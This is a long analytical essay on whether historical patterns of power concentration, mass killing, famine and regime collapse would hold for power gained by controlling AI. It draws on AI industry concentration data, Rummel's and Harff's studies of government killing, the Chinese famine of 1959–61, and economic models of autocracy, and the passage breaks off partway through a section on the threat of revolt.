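# Whether historical patterns of power concentration and collapse apply to AI-enabled power

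## What power concentration and collapse mean, and whether AI concentrates power

Rulers and small elites with great power over a society have often killed, starved or coerced large numbers of people, and sooner or later they have lost that power. Researchers in AI governance, the study of how societies can steer artificial intelligence, ask whether either pattern would hold for AI-enabled power. This is power that comes from controlling AI systems that do work people used to do, including fighting, governing and surveillance. The patterns might not hold because every regime in the historical record depended on human labour. People had to carry the rifles and grow the food, and a ruler who lost the cooperation of enough of them risked losing power.

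The historical record is hard to apply to AI-enabled power. A person who expects an AI-backed tyranny to fall because past tyrannies did may be counting on mutinies and strikes that an automated state would never face. It would also be a mistake to assume that such a state would kill on the scale of Stalin's, since some of that killing came from a fear of rivals that a ruler with obedient machines might not feel. The claim that all tyrannies ended is partly true by construction, because any list of past tyrannies leaves out the ones still standing, such as the Kim family's in North Korea, which has lasted since 1948.

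A three-step test helps with both errors. The steps are to identify a historical pattern, work out what caused it, and judge whether that cause would still operate if AI did the work. Strikes, for example, have forced concessions from governments because output stops when workers stay at home. If machines produce the output, a strike no longer stops it, so we can't infer from past strikes that future ones would succeed. Foreign conquest, by contrast, has ended regimes because another state was stronger, and that cause would still operate in an automated economy unless the regime also outgrew its rivals. The last step is always an inference, since no state has yet run on AI labour, and it can be no more reliable than the causal account behind it.

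### Power and its sources

*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Stead and Hobbs, defines power as an actor's ability to secure outcomes it favours, even when others resist. The wording is adapted from the sociologist Max Weber, who described power as the probability that someone in a social relationship can carry out their own will despite resistance. Power concentrates when one person or a small group gains a larger share of that ability. AI could therefore make everyone more capable and still concentrate power, if a few people gained much faster than the rest.

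Another sociologist, Michael Mann, traced power to four sources in the first volume of *The Sources of Social Power* (1986). Ideological power comes from shaping what people believe and hold sacred, as when a medieval pope excommunicated a king. Economic power comes from controlling what people need to live, as when one company provides nearly all the jobs in a town. A general whose tanks can surround the parliament has military power. Political power, in Mann's narrower sense, is the capacity to administer a territory from a centre, as a tax office does when it bills every household. Each kind of power can be used to gain the others, but only imperfectly. A billionaire can fund a candidate but cannot order an arrest. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), which draws on Mann, divides control over information into control over knowledge, which research bodies and databases supply, and control over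 stories, which the media supply. It finds that AI's influence has so far been most obvious in those two areas.

### Three events called collapse

A ruler can fall while the regime survives, as in October 1964, when Nikita Khrushchev's colleagues removed him as Soviet leader and the Communist Party went on governing as before. Regime breakdown is the end of a set of rules about who governs. Portugal's dictatorship ended this way in April 1974, when army officers overthrew it, but the Portuguese state kept its borders and ministries. State collapse is the end or break-up of the state itself, as happened to the Soviet Union in December 1991.

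AI could make one of these events rarer without affecting the others. A ruler who replaced ambitious generals with machines would have less reason to fear a coup, but the machines would not by themselves save a bankrupt state or keep a restless province from breaking away. Writers on AI risk also use "collapse" for something much larger than the fall of any historical regime. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines irreversible civilizational collapse as the permanent loss of the capacity to preserve or restore a viable civilization.

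### What extreme concentration would involve

Some definitions of AI-driven concentration are easy to meet. The one in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, covers any AI-driven concentration of power and resources that distributes benefits unfairly. One respondent thought this definition had already been met, citing how much of the S&P 500 stock index consists of ten companies, most of them now AI companies.

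Stead and Hobbs define extreme concentration more strictly, with three conditions. First, AI must enable a single actor or small group to acquire power. This could happen through exclusive access to the best systems, through control of chips and data centres, or by combining AI that others also have with something those others lack, such as a security service. Second, the actor must use that power to disempower a majority of people, whether politically, economically, by force or by controlling what they know. Third, the arrangement must become entrenched, so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

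Past tyrannies satisfied the second condition without AI. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, cites the Khmer Rouge, who murdered a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979. They then lost the country to a Vietnamese invasion. Such regimes failed to entrench themselves, and each method of entrenchment that Stead and Hobbs list in effect removes an old cause of change. On their list, AI replaces the senior officials who might have turned on the leader, and the workers and soldiers whose cooperation the leader had to bargain for. A self-reinforcing lead keeps foreign rivals from catching up. Values built into AI systems outlast the person who chose them, which is one form of what the literature calls lock-in.

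Handing work to machines does not meet this demanding standard. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people who delegate heavily to AI may still have the right to decide, other systems to switch to, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Anyone predicting permanent disempowerment has to explain how all three would stop working.

### Two forces said to concentrate power

The first force is the automation of labour. Large undertakings have needed many people. According to 80,000 Hours, the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million to operate. Their leaders had to persuade these people that the work was acceptable, or at least pay them. With AI workers, a small group could act without needing so many people to cooperate. Income would shift from wage earners to the far smaller number of people who own capital. Automation could also weaken a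 government's financial reason to look after its citizens, an idea known as the intelligence curse, and let plotters seize a state without recruiting soldiers.

The second force is a runaway lead in AI research. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) compare the growth of human research effort, which is less than 5% a year, with the growth of AI training. The computation used in the largest training runs had been growing about 4.5-fold a year, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result about threefold a year. Together, these increase effective training more than tenfold a year. Improvements made after the main training run add perhaps another factor of three, bringing the total above thirtyfold. They argue that once AI systems can do the work of human researchers, total research effort would start to grow at roughly that rate.

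That argument is about the speed of progress worldwide. For that progress to concentrate power, one developer has to automate AI research before the others, use the result to build better AI researchers, and pull ahead faster than competitors can copy it. Automation alone could shift power from workers to owners even with many rival developers, but the research loop would affect how many owners there are.

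### Who controls AI in late 2026

How concentrated AI is depends heavily on which part of the industry one measures. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compares the parts on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which competition authorities use. The index squares each supplier's market share, adds the squares and multiplies the sum by 10,000:

HHI = 10,000 × (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

A monopoly scores 10,000, and US agencies treat any market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Dividing 10,000 by a market's score gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce that score.

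| Part of the industry, July 2026 | Largest share | Index | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of leading AI models | 19% (one firm) | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | 63% (three firms) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (one firm) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | 1 |

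The figure for models is the least reliable because it comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests on to many companies' models. It misses people who use a company's own products directly, and OpenAI alone has around a billion of them. Counting by country also gives a different result. The index for the nationality of leading developers rose from about 2,977 in 2023 to a provisional 5,539 in 2026, as development consolidated in the United States and China. Competition among many firms does little to prevent concentrated power if two governments can give orders to most of them.

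Control of the hardware is more concentrated, but it is split among several companies and countries. Nvidia's chips made up 83% of AI chip sales by value in the first quarter of 2026, according to Stead and Hobbs. Nvidia is American, TSMC is Taiwanese and ASML is Dutch, while China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal that chipmakers need. Akimitsu notes that China banned gallium exports to the United States in 2024. Controlling one of these supplies mostly gives a country or company the power to deny AI to others, and anyone seeking a monopoly would have to secure all of them.

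Ownership of the finished chips is concentrated in a few companies. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Stead and Hobbs put the share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google alone at over two-thirds. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch's data, which put Meta's share at roughly 10% and so leave about 61% for the other four companies together.

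The developers of the best-known models mostly rent their computing hardware. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power each developer used in December 2025, expressed as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips. The median estimates are 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, about 1 million for Meta's AI laboratory and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Anthropic agreed to rent an entire data centre from xAI, a competitor that is now part of SpaceX.

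Few organisations can afford to join them. Morales (2026) reported in *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* that expected spending for 2026 alone was $745 billion. Klein (2026) calculates in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* that US businesses' investment in computers, telecoms equipment and data-centre buildings reached 2.5% of national output in the third quarter, compared with a stable average of 1.3% from 2009 to 2024. According to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You), Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in that quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The spending strains even the largest companies. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital expenditure at five of them would overtake their operating cash flow in the same quarter. Companies that spend more than their operations bring in need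 outside money, which investors can withhold.

### The case that power stays spread out

Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, argued that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, meaning that one firm can serve it more cheaply than several. Training a model is expensive but answering one more question costs little, which favours the firm with the most customers. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, reply that only the best model is expensive. They argue that capability rises slowly with extra computation and algorithms keep improving, so a rival can match the leader's model six months later for a fraction of the cost. They also argue that a large user base does not bring further growth as it does in social media. Developers now improve models largely through reinforcement learning, in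 which a model is trained on problems with checkable answers, and this depends more on well-built training environments than on users' data.

This argument is persuasive as economics, and the spread of computing capacity across five developers fits it, but it is incomplete as an argument about power. A customer may be content with a cheap model that is six months behind, but a six-month lead could decide a cyberattack or a struggle for control of a state. Goldstein and Salib also leave out chips and cloud computing, where concentration is often greater than in models.

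The spread among developers may not last either. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five best-resourced developers together used less than half of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's capacity was growing faster than the total. If the two together start with 20% and quadruple their capacity each year while the world's triples, their share will grow by a third annually, doubling in about two and a half years and reaching roughly 80% within five.

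Open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters for anyone to download and run, are a more direct check. Since January 2026, the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. In cyber skills, which bear more closely on coercion, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of six to seven months as of October. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured a lag of four to seven months for GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026, compared with six to ten months in earlier tests. The US government's CAISI judged the same model significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Both assessments can be right, because models now improve a lot in a few months.

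Even if open models stay a constant few months behind the best closed models, the gap in capability can grow. If research sped up tenfold, a four-month lag would amount to forty months of progress at the present rate. Comparisons of released models also miss those that companies use only internally. And a downloaded model still needs chips to run, so a citizen with a copy of the parameters can do far less with it than a government with a million processors.

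The argument therefore depends heavily on the research feedback loop, which may prove weak. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that automated AI research could accelerate progress only slightly, or not at all, in which case no developer could keep a large lead. Hardware limits are one reason this could happen. Epoch calculates that once the leading developers have absorbed most of the world's computing capacity, keeping up fourfold annual growth would require capital spending to more than double every year, from a base of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. The economy could not sustain that unless AI were already speeding up growth dramatically. However, better algorithms need no new factories, so a loop that ran mainly on software could for a while advance faster than data centres could be built. How far such a loop could run is the least settled point in the argument.

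Regulation might also keep power dispersed. Voters, courts, the press and most of today's powerful people stand to lose from extreme concentration, and 80,000 Hours expects them to resist it if they can see it coming. But existing rules target other problems. The White House's voluntary framework reviews certain closed models for cyber risk and reportedly leaves out open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Akimitsu observes that US antitrust law cannot reach suppliers under foreign or state control. Stronger government oversight of AI companies would make it harder for a company to seize power, but could make it easier for officials to do so.

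Competition among developers does little to slow the other force, the automation of labour. Ten rival companies selling cheap AI workers would displace as many people as one, and a ruler could buy from any of them. In Goldstein and Salib's own illustrative future, AI companies have thin profit margins and reduce inequality of wealth, but are still immensely powerful. Slow adoption would slow automation, but the evidence on adoption is mixed. Klein finds that business investment in software is still growing at its pace from before ChatGPT, which suggests that many companies have changed less than the building of data centres implies. But businesses are clearly handing over some kinds of work very quickly. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, in a market where demand was growing fastest for coding and other tasks that AI agents carry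 out.

Distrust of the machines could also hold rulers back. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, because "machine loyalty" is no loyalty at all and because automation will leave them with growing numbers of redundant, disaffected citizens. The first argument depends on how reliably AI systems obey their operators. The second is weaker, because discontented people endangered past rulers when they could stop working or win over the soldiers sent against them, and a fully automated state would need neither human workers nor human soldiers.

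## Mass killing, famine and forced labour under concentrated power

The fear of a ruler who needs neither workers nor soldiers draws on the historical claim that people who hold unchecked power tend to kill on a vast scale. The best-known attempt to measure this is *20th Century Democide*, a chapter of the political scientist Rudolph Rummel's 1994 book *Death by Government*. Rummel coined the word "democide" for killing by governments outside battle. His count includes executions, massacres, deaths in labour camps, and deaths from famines that a government caused on purpose or chose to ignore.

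### Rummel's count of government killing

Rummel estimated that governments killed almost 170 million people outside battle between 1900 and 1987, compared with about 38.5 million battle deaths in all the wars of the same period. When he grouped governments by how far their power was checked, totalitarian governments accounted for about 138 million of the 170 million deaths, authoritarian ones for most of the rest, and democracies for about 1%. He concluded that governments kill more people when their power is less constrained.

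He did not think power was the only cause. Racial hatred, ideology and competition for resources also help to explain particular massacres. In his account, they make killing more likely once a government has near-absolute power and an event such as a war, a failed coup or a famine gives it an excuse. Democracies rarely reach that point because their officials belong to parties, churches, unions and ministries with competing interests. A faction that wanted to murder its fellow citizens would struggle to win over the others, and someone would probably leak the plan to the press.

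The totals are much less reliable than they look. Rummel collected over 8,100 estimates from more than a thousand sources, worked out a low and a high figure for each regime, and settled on a figure in between. Barbara Harff, a political scientist who studies genocide, objected that the numbers he chose were almost always skewed towards the highest guesses. He later raised his total by 92 million, to 262 million, because he had increased his figure for colonial deaths and concluded that the Chinese government had intended the deaths in the famine of 1959–61.

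Dulić (2004), in *Tito's Slaughterhouse*, checked the method against one country, Yugoslavia. He found that the estimates came largely from hearsay and highly biased authors, and that demographic research pointed to far fewer killings. He also criticised the assumption that overestimates and underestimates tend to cancel out. They don't when the estimates are far apart, because an underestimate cannot go below zero but an overestimate has no upper limit. If one writer claims 50,000 deaths and another claims a million, the midpoint is 525,000, even if the true figure is 50,000.

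Rummel estimated that almost 40 million people died in the Gulag, the Soviet system of forced-labour camps, over some 70 years. Those deaths make up nearly two-thirds of his Soviet total of almost 62 million. Historians who gained access to the camp records around 1990 found far fewer. Roughly 18 million people passed through the camps and labour colonies under Stalin, where they cut timber, mined gold and dug canals, and the records list fewer than two million deaths. The true toll was higher, because the records leave out many people who died in transit, in exile settlements or soon after release, but these omissions are unlikely to explain a twentyfold gap.

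Even a correction this large would not change the ranking of regimes. Removing the entire Gulag figure would leave about 130 million deaths, three-quarters of them under totalitarian governments. However, the ranking depends largely on the Soviet Union, Communist China and Nazi Germany, which account for about 70% of the original total. Besides unchecked power, the three shared other traits, including large populations and leaders who wanted to remake society, so the totals alone are not enough to determine how much of the killing was due to power.

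In Cambodia, the Khmer Rouge killed a larger share of their people than any of the three did. Rummel put it at over 31% in less than four years. Harff first used estimates of 1.9 to 3 million deaths in a population of about 7 million, then lowered them after reading a CIA demographic study that suggested 1.2 to 1.3 million. Even the lowest of these figures is more than one person in six. The victims included supposed class enemies, urban Chinese, the Muslim Cham minority and loyal members of the Khmer Rouge.

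### Why some crises end in mass killing

A better test of the link compares governments that killed on a large scale with governments in similar trouble that did not. *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?* (Harff, 2003) makes this comparison for 126 civil wars and regime collapses that began between 1955 and 1997. In 35 of them, a government or a rival authority then committed genocide, in which the killers define their victims mainly by communal identity, such as ethnicity or religion, or politicide, in which they define them mainly by political opposition. Harff recorded conditions in each country a year before the killing began and used logistic regression, a method for estimating the odds of a yes-or-no outcome, to find which conditions distinguished the 35 cases from the rest.

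| Condition in a country already in crisis | Odds ratio | Chance of mass killing if this is the only risk factor |
|---|---|---|
| Autocratic government | 3.50 | 9.0% |
| Earlier genocide or politicide since 1955 | 3.39 | 9.0% |
| Low openness to trade | 2.58 | 7.0% |
| Ruling elite drawn from an ethnic minority | 2.56 | 6.9% |
| Ruling elite with an exclusionary ideology | 2.55 | 6.9% |
| More political upheaval in the previous 15 years | 1.70 | 4.7% |

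The odds of mass killing were 3.5 times as high when an autocracy entered a crisis as when a full or partial democracy did. A country in crisis had a 2.8% chance of mass killing if it had none of the six risk factors and a 90% chance if it had all six (uncertainty range 66% to 98%).

The figure for autocracy comes closest to testing Rummel's claim directly, because the study defines an autocracy as a system whose chief executive faces few or no institutional constraints. It supports the claim moderately. Weak constraints on the executive roughly tripled the risk, but with no other risk factor present, more than nine in ten such crises would still not lead to mass killing. The study also provides little information about scale, because Harff counted both the killing of about 900 Baha'is in Iran and the killings in Cambodia as episodes.

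Harff's model correctly classified 26 of the 35 crises that led to mass killing and 66 of the 91 that did not, which means it raised 25 false alarms. The nine mass killings it missed include Idi Amin's in Uganda and those that followed the 1973 coup in Chile. Harff tested the model on the same cases she used to build it. Hazlett re-examined it with more than ten years of new data in *New Lessons Learned?* (2011) and found that without adjustments it did not produce "a meaningful or usable forecast". He described an earlier genocide and the ethnic character of the elite as warning signs "previously thought to be important". Those two factors also had the weakest statistical support in Harff's original results.

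Political upheaval is more consistently linked to mass killing. All but one of the 37 episodes on Harff's full list began during or just after a civil war, a revolution or another abrupt change of regime. Other statistical studies that Harff reviews support this link. Matthew Krain found that genocides and politicides often follow sudden transfers of power, when new leaders suppress their opponents. Benjamin Valentino, Paul Huth and Dylan Balch-Lindsay found in 2004 that mass civilian deaths were most likely in civil wars in which the regime faced a major armed challenge. Harff concludes that a regime's power is "a permissive condition, not a root cause", meaning that it removes obstacles to mass killing but does not supply a reason for it.

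The 2003 study covers only countries already in crisis, so it doesn't show how often each kind of government enters one. Full democracies rarely do, while partial democracies, especially poor ones, enter crises more often than autocracies. An entrenched autocracy may therefore be more dangerous than a fragile democracy when threatened, but face threats less often. Saudi Arabia has an autocratic government and, in Harff's coding, an exclusionary ideology, yet its executions number in the hundreds. If AI made a state very stable, that state might resemble Saudi Arabia more than Cambodia.

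### Famine and the accountability of governments

A famine can kill millions without anyone ordering a killing. Sen (1999), in *Democracy as a Universal Value*, argues that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent, democratic country with a relatively free press. He reasons that famines are easy to prevent if a government makes a serious effort. The victims are mostly the poorest people, who can buy food if a public employment programme pays them wages. A government that faces elections and critical newspapers has a strong reason to make that effort.

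India had famines under British rule, the last in 1943, and they stopped once the country had multiparty elections and a free press. China was in many ways doing better economically than India, but its government left disastrous policies in place for three years while nearly 30 million people died.

Later evidence supports a weaker version of the claim. The World Peace Foundation's *Democracy’s Famine Prevention Record in Post-Colonial Africa* covers 22 famines. Thirteen happened in autocracies without meaningful elections, eight in autocracies with unfree elections, one in an electoral democracy (Nigeria in 2016), and none in a liberal democracy. These counts exaggerate the contrast, because autocracies governed most of Africa for much of this period and would have had most of the famines even if the type of government made no difference. Seventeen of the famines also happened during armed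 conflicts. Other researchers have identified famines under elected governments in the Indian state of Bihar in 1966, in Malawi in 2002 and in Niger in 2005. Whether democracies have a perfect record depends on how deadly a food crisis must be to count as a famine, and on which elected governments count as democracies.

Plümper and Neumayer (2009) argue in *Famine mortality, rational political inactivity, and international food aid* that any government, democratic or not, may find it politically rational to do nothing about a famine. They expect democracies to have fewer famine deaths, but not zero, and to act more decisively when a famine threatens a larger share of the population. Nigeria fits this account. Its famine struck the northeast during the Boko Haram insurgency, and the World Peace Foundation notes that ethnic minorities there had no effective voice in federal decisions.

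### Why China's grain regions starved

Estimates of the deaths in China's famine of 1959–61 range from 16.5 million to 45 million. Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, show that the countryside as a whole had enough food to prevent it. The government took part of each harvest to feed the cities, to export and to store. After it took its share of the 1959 harvest, villages still held an average of 2,329 calories per person per day. Allowing for the smaller needs of children and the elderly, Meng, Qian and Yared calculate that people needed an average of 804 calories to stay alive and 1,871 for heavy labour and healthy child development. Yet the death rate peaked the following spring.

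Official figures from this period are unreliable, so Meng and colleagues used statistics that the government corrected after Mao's death, and also estimated harvests independently from weather, land and population data. The government would have had to take 73% of the harvest in 1959, three to four times the reported share, to push average rural supplies below the survival level. With average supplies above that level, so many people could have died only if food was very unequally distributed across the countryside.

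The deaths also followed an unexpected pattern. Across 19 provinces, death rates were higher where farmers produced more grain per person, and this was true only in the famine years. Meng and colleagues trace the pattern to the way the state set its grain quotas. Officials fixed each region's quota in advance, using past harvests to predict the next one, and aimed to leave villagers enough food to keep working. Suppose they expected a harvest of E per person and planned to leave an amount c. The quota was then E − c. If the actual harvest was H, the villagers kept:

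H − (E − c) = c − (E − H)

The whole shortfall, E − H, came out of the villagers' food rather than the state's share. Productive regions had larger shortfalls because the same percentage drop removes more grain from a larger harvest.

A hypothetical example shows how this can starve people on the better farmland. Two regions of equal population expect harvests of 100 and 60 units per person. The state plans to leave 50 in each, so it sets quotas of 50 and 10. Both harvests then fall by 20%, to 80 and 48, but the state still collects its full quotas, which leaves 30 units per person in the first region and 38 in the second. If a person needs 32 to survive, people in the more productive region starve, even though the average across the two regions is 34.

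Meng and colleagues estimate that this mechanism explains 32–43% of the deaths. They cite Kung and Chen, who attribute about 16% to political radicalism, which led provinces to hand over more grain. Fixed quotas resulted partly from poor communication between villages and the capital, including false harvest reports. Peasants also had no way to protect themselves from a bad plan, because the state had banned private grain stores and private trade and stopped people from leaving their villages. The state began a systematic response only in the summer of 1960, after much of the dying, and ended the famine in 1961 by sending large amounts of grain to the countryside.

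This evidence makes it hard to treat all the deaths as intentional, as Rummel later did. Many of these people died because the government was determined to collect grain on a fixed schedule and nobody could make it stop. Better information might have saved many of them, but only if the government had been willing to take less grain.

### Evidence against a simple link

Democracies have also killed civilians in large numbers. Rummel's own list includes the bombing of German and Japanese cities, the massacres of Filipinos during the American conquest, deaths in British concentration camps in South Africa, starvation under the British blockade of Germany during and after the First World War, and French killings in Algeria. He replies that officials hid these acts from the public, so they too were cases of unchecked power. The British government did disguise its bombing of working-class housing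 as attacks on military targets, but its blockade of Germany was open policy.

A simpler explanation is that the victims had no vote. Harff points out that in nineteenth-century Australia and the United States, ideologies that justified destroying indigenous peoples coexisted with democratic institutions for the white majority. Sen's examples of famine include Ireland and India under British rule. Elections and a free press mainly protect the people a government has to answer to. A country could therefore remain democratic at home and still use AI-enabled power brutally against people elsewhere.

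Mass killing can also happen under an elected government. By mid-1989 the JVP, a Marxist movement in Sri Lanka, was close to defeating the elected government militarily. In July the government let the army act without restraint, and death squads killed young men across the poor rural areas where the JVP had most of its support. Harff estimates that 13,000 to 30,000 people died. The killings stopped in January 1990, when the JVP's leadership was gone and its supporters were too frightened to act.

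Centralised government in general seems to have little effect on how people treat enemies in war. *Social complexity is not strongly predictive of indiscriminate killing of wartime enemies* (Basava, 2025) scored 73 societies from 1 to 8, with a point for each group of enemies they tended to kill: male and female infants, children, younger adults and older adults. In 33 of the societies, warriors at least sometimes killed people from all eight groups. A combined measure of population, political centralisation and levels of government had an estimated effect of −0.13 on the score, with a 95% interval from −0.83 to 0.58. Societies that expanded by conquest scored about one point higher, but the 95% interval for that estimate also included zero. An earlier study of 42 societies by Keith Otterbein, however, found that centralised ones were more likely to kill women and children.

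Basava's result is weak evidence about modern dictators. The sample excludes wars between nation-states from 1914 onwards and concerns the treatment of enemies, whereas most of the people who died under Stalin and Mao were their own subjects. A centralised society can also place strong checks on its rulers. The study does count against the idea that hierarchy by itself makes people more murderous.

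### Fear, extraction and ideology

If concentrated power makes mass killing possible but does not itself motivate it, the effect of AI depends on which motives remain. In the cases above, rulers seem to have killed or starved people because they feared losing power, because they wanted labour or resources, and because they believed on ideological grounds that some people were unfit to live in the new society. Many episodes combined these motives, but AI would probably affect each of them differently.

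Fear drove the killings in Sri Lanka and in Indonesia in 1965–66, where the army and its allies killed between 500,000 and a million people after a coup attempt that they blamed on Communists. Basava's review of research on mass killing finds that insecure regimes resort to it when they believe their existence is at stake. A ruler whom nobody could overthrow would have less of this motive. But someone who used AI to seize power would first have to go through an abrupt transition, which is when past rulers were most likely to turn on their opponents, and many people might die before the new ruler felt secure. Rulers can also fear threats that do not exist, as the Khmer Rouge did when they killed their own loyal cadres.

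Extraction explains much of the Chinese famine and part of the Gulag, as well as the forced collection of rubber in King Leopold II's Congo. Forcing people to work makes little sense if machines can do the work more cheaply. But land, minerals and energy would still be valuable, and rulers who want land have less reason to keep its inhabitants alive than rulers who want workers. Harff cites a category of "developmental" genocides, in which settlers and governments destroyed indigenous peoples who resisted the seizure of their land. Basava reports Otterbein's similar argument that conquest for land can be more exterminatory than conquest for slaves. By making labour less valuable but leaving resources scarce, AI could end forced labour but make the seizure of land and other resources deadlier.

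AI seems least likely to weaken the motive of exclusionary ideology. The Khmer Rouge killed the Cham although the Cham posed no obvious threat, and Harff attributes the largest death tolls on Rummel's list to attempts to remake society according to an ideology. In her 2003 coding, exclusionary ideologies also include those of East Germany, Turkey, and, until the 1980s, Taiwan and South Korea, so such an ideology does not lead to mass killing on its own. 80,000 Hours accepts that a leader who was certain to stay in power would have no rational incentive to torture dissidents, but notes that spite and fanaticism could remain. A fanatic with an automated economy would also lose a practical reason for restraint, because he would no longer need the work of the people he wanted to exclude.

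## Why rulers have had an economic stake in their people

Even a ruler who cares nothing for his subjects can lose money by mistreating them. Dead subjects pay no taxes, and farmers who expect soldiers to take the whole harvest plant less. Economists have used this reasoning to explain why brutal governments often keep order and build roads. People have also sometimes won money or the vote by threatening to revolt. AI could weaken both rulers' economic dependence on their subjects and the threat of revolt, but these have different causes, and one might weaken without the other.

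### The stationary bandit

Warlords ruled much of China in the 1920s. They taxed people heavily and pocketed much of the money, yet most people in the territory of one warlord, Feng Yu-hsiang, apparently preferred him to the roving bandits his army fought. Olson (1993) explains why in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*. A roving bandit takes everything he can carry, because whatever he leaves will go to the next bandit. A bandit who settles down and keeps other thieves out can collect every year, so he gains by taking only part of what people produce and leaving them a reason to produce more. Such a ruler, whom Olson calls a stationary bandit, also gains from paying for public goods, such as peace and roads, whenever the extra tax they bring in exceeds their cost.

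How much a ruler spends on public goods depends on his share of the benefit. If he collects a third of any extra income, he gets a third of the gain from a new road but pays the whole cost. He therefore stops when another dollar would add only three dollars to national income, although his subjects would gain from much more spending.

McGuire and Olson (1996), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, turned this argument into a mathematical model. A simplified version with invented numbers illustrates it. Let national output be:

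Y = A√G(1 − t)

Here A is people's productivity, G is public spending and t is the tax rate. The square root means that each extra unit of public spending adds less than the one before, and the factor (1 − t) means that people work less as taxes rise. The ruler keeps his tax revenue minus what he spends on public goods:

tY − G = A·t(1 − t)·√G − G

The product t(1 − t) is largest when t = 1/2, so he takes half of all income. That leaves him with (A/4)√G − G, which is largest when √G = A/8.

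| Illustration | Tax rate | Public spending | Output | People keep | Ruler keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler, productivity 80 | 50% | 100 | 400 | 200 | 100 |
| Ruler, productivity 40 | 50% | 25 | 100 | 50 | 25 |
| Ruler, productivity 160 | 50% | 400 | 1,600 | 800 | 400 |
| Ruler, productivity 80, plus 500 from oil | 50% | 100 | 400 | 200 | 600 |
| Voters, productivity 80 | 25% | 225 | 900 | 675 | 0 |

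In this model, the ruler cuts public spending by three-quarters when people's productivity halves. An outside income of 500, whether from oil or from machines that need no workers, makes him richer but doesn't change his taxes or public spending, because he would still lose 100 a year if he stopped taxing people and funding public goods. On these assumptions, AI income alone would not make a ruler neglect his people. He would neglect them if AI made their work less valuable, and he would invest more in them if AI tools made them more productive.

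That result depends on taxation having no downside for the ruler beyond the money he spends on public goods. If collecting taxes also took effort or provoked unrest, a ruler with plenty of oil money might not bother. He would then have no financial reason to fund the public goods.

The last row of the table assumes that voters earn all the income and spend all tax revenue on public goods. They choose half the ruler's tax rate and more than twice his public spending. McGuire and Olson similarly prove that, in general, a majority that earns its living in the market redistributes less to itself than an autocrat does to himself, because high taxes also shrink the majority's own earnings.

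Local democracy under an autocrat would do little to close this gap. Azfar and McGuire (2001), in *The Natural Economic Advantage of Dictatorship over Democracy*, show that an elected local government would choose not to raise taxes of its own, because the autocrat's taxes are already higher than residents would want. In the paper's illustration, a local tax of one percentage point would pay for about 4 more units of public goods but would lower people's after-tax income from 200 to about 196.

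A ruler's security also affects how much he takes. Olson argues that a ruler who expects to fall soon will seize any asset worth more than the taxes it would yield before then. Ignoring interest, a ruler who expects to last five years gains more by seizing a workshop worth 100 than by taxing it at 10 a year, but one who expects to last twenty gains more by taxing it. AI could give rulers a reason to take less by making them more secure, provided people still produced something to tax.

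Rulers' economic stake in their people has never guaranteed decent treatment. Olson compares the stationary bandit to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle, but ranchers keep cattle only while they are profitable. The planners behind China's famine wanted farmers fit to work, and still starved them. Olson also observes that hunter-gatherers had little reason to conquer or enslave one another, because a captive could not produce enough beyond his own food to make guarding him worthwhile. By the same reasoning, people in an AI economy could do useful work and still be worth nothing to a ruler if they produced less than it took to keep them.

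### How the threat of revolt wins concessions

People who produce little may still be able to frighten a government. Acemoglu and Robinson, in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), model a country in which a small elite governs and a poorer majority can revolt. If it revolts, it takes over the whole economy, but the fighting destroys some of the country's income. Let θ (theta) be the elite's share of income and μ (mu) the share that a revolt would destroy. The majority receives a share 1 − θ without a revolt and 1 − μ after one, so it gains from revolting when:

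θ > μ

Suppose 100 people have a total income of 1,000, and an elite of 10 receives 600 of it. The other 90 share 400, or about 4.4 each. A revolt that destroyed 30% of all income would leave them 700 to share, or about 7.8 each, so their threat to revolt is credible. A revolt that destroyed 70% would leave them only 3.3 each, and the elite could safely ignore them.

To head off the less destructive revolt, the elite has to raise the majority's income from 400 to 700, which costs it half of its own 600. Its alternative is repression, which also destroys income. If repression costs everyone 20% of their income, the elite keeps 480, more than the 300 it would have after conceding. If repression costs 60%, the elite keeps only 240 and prefers to concede.

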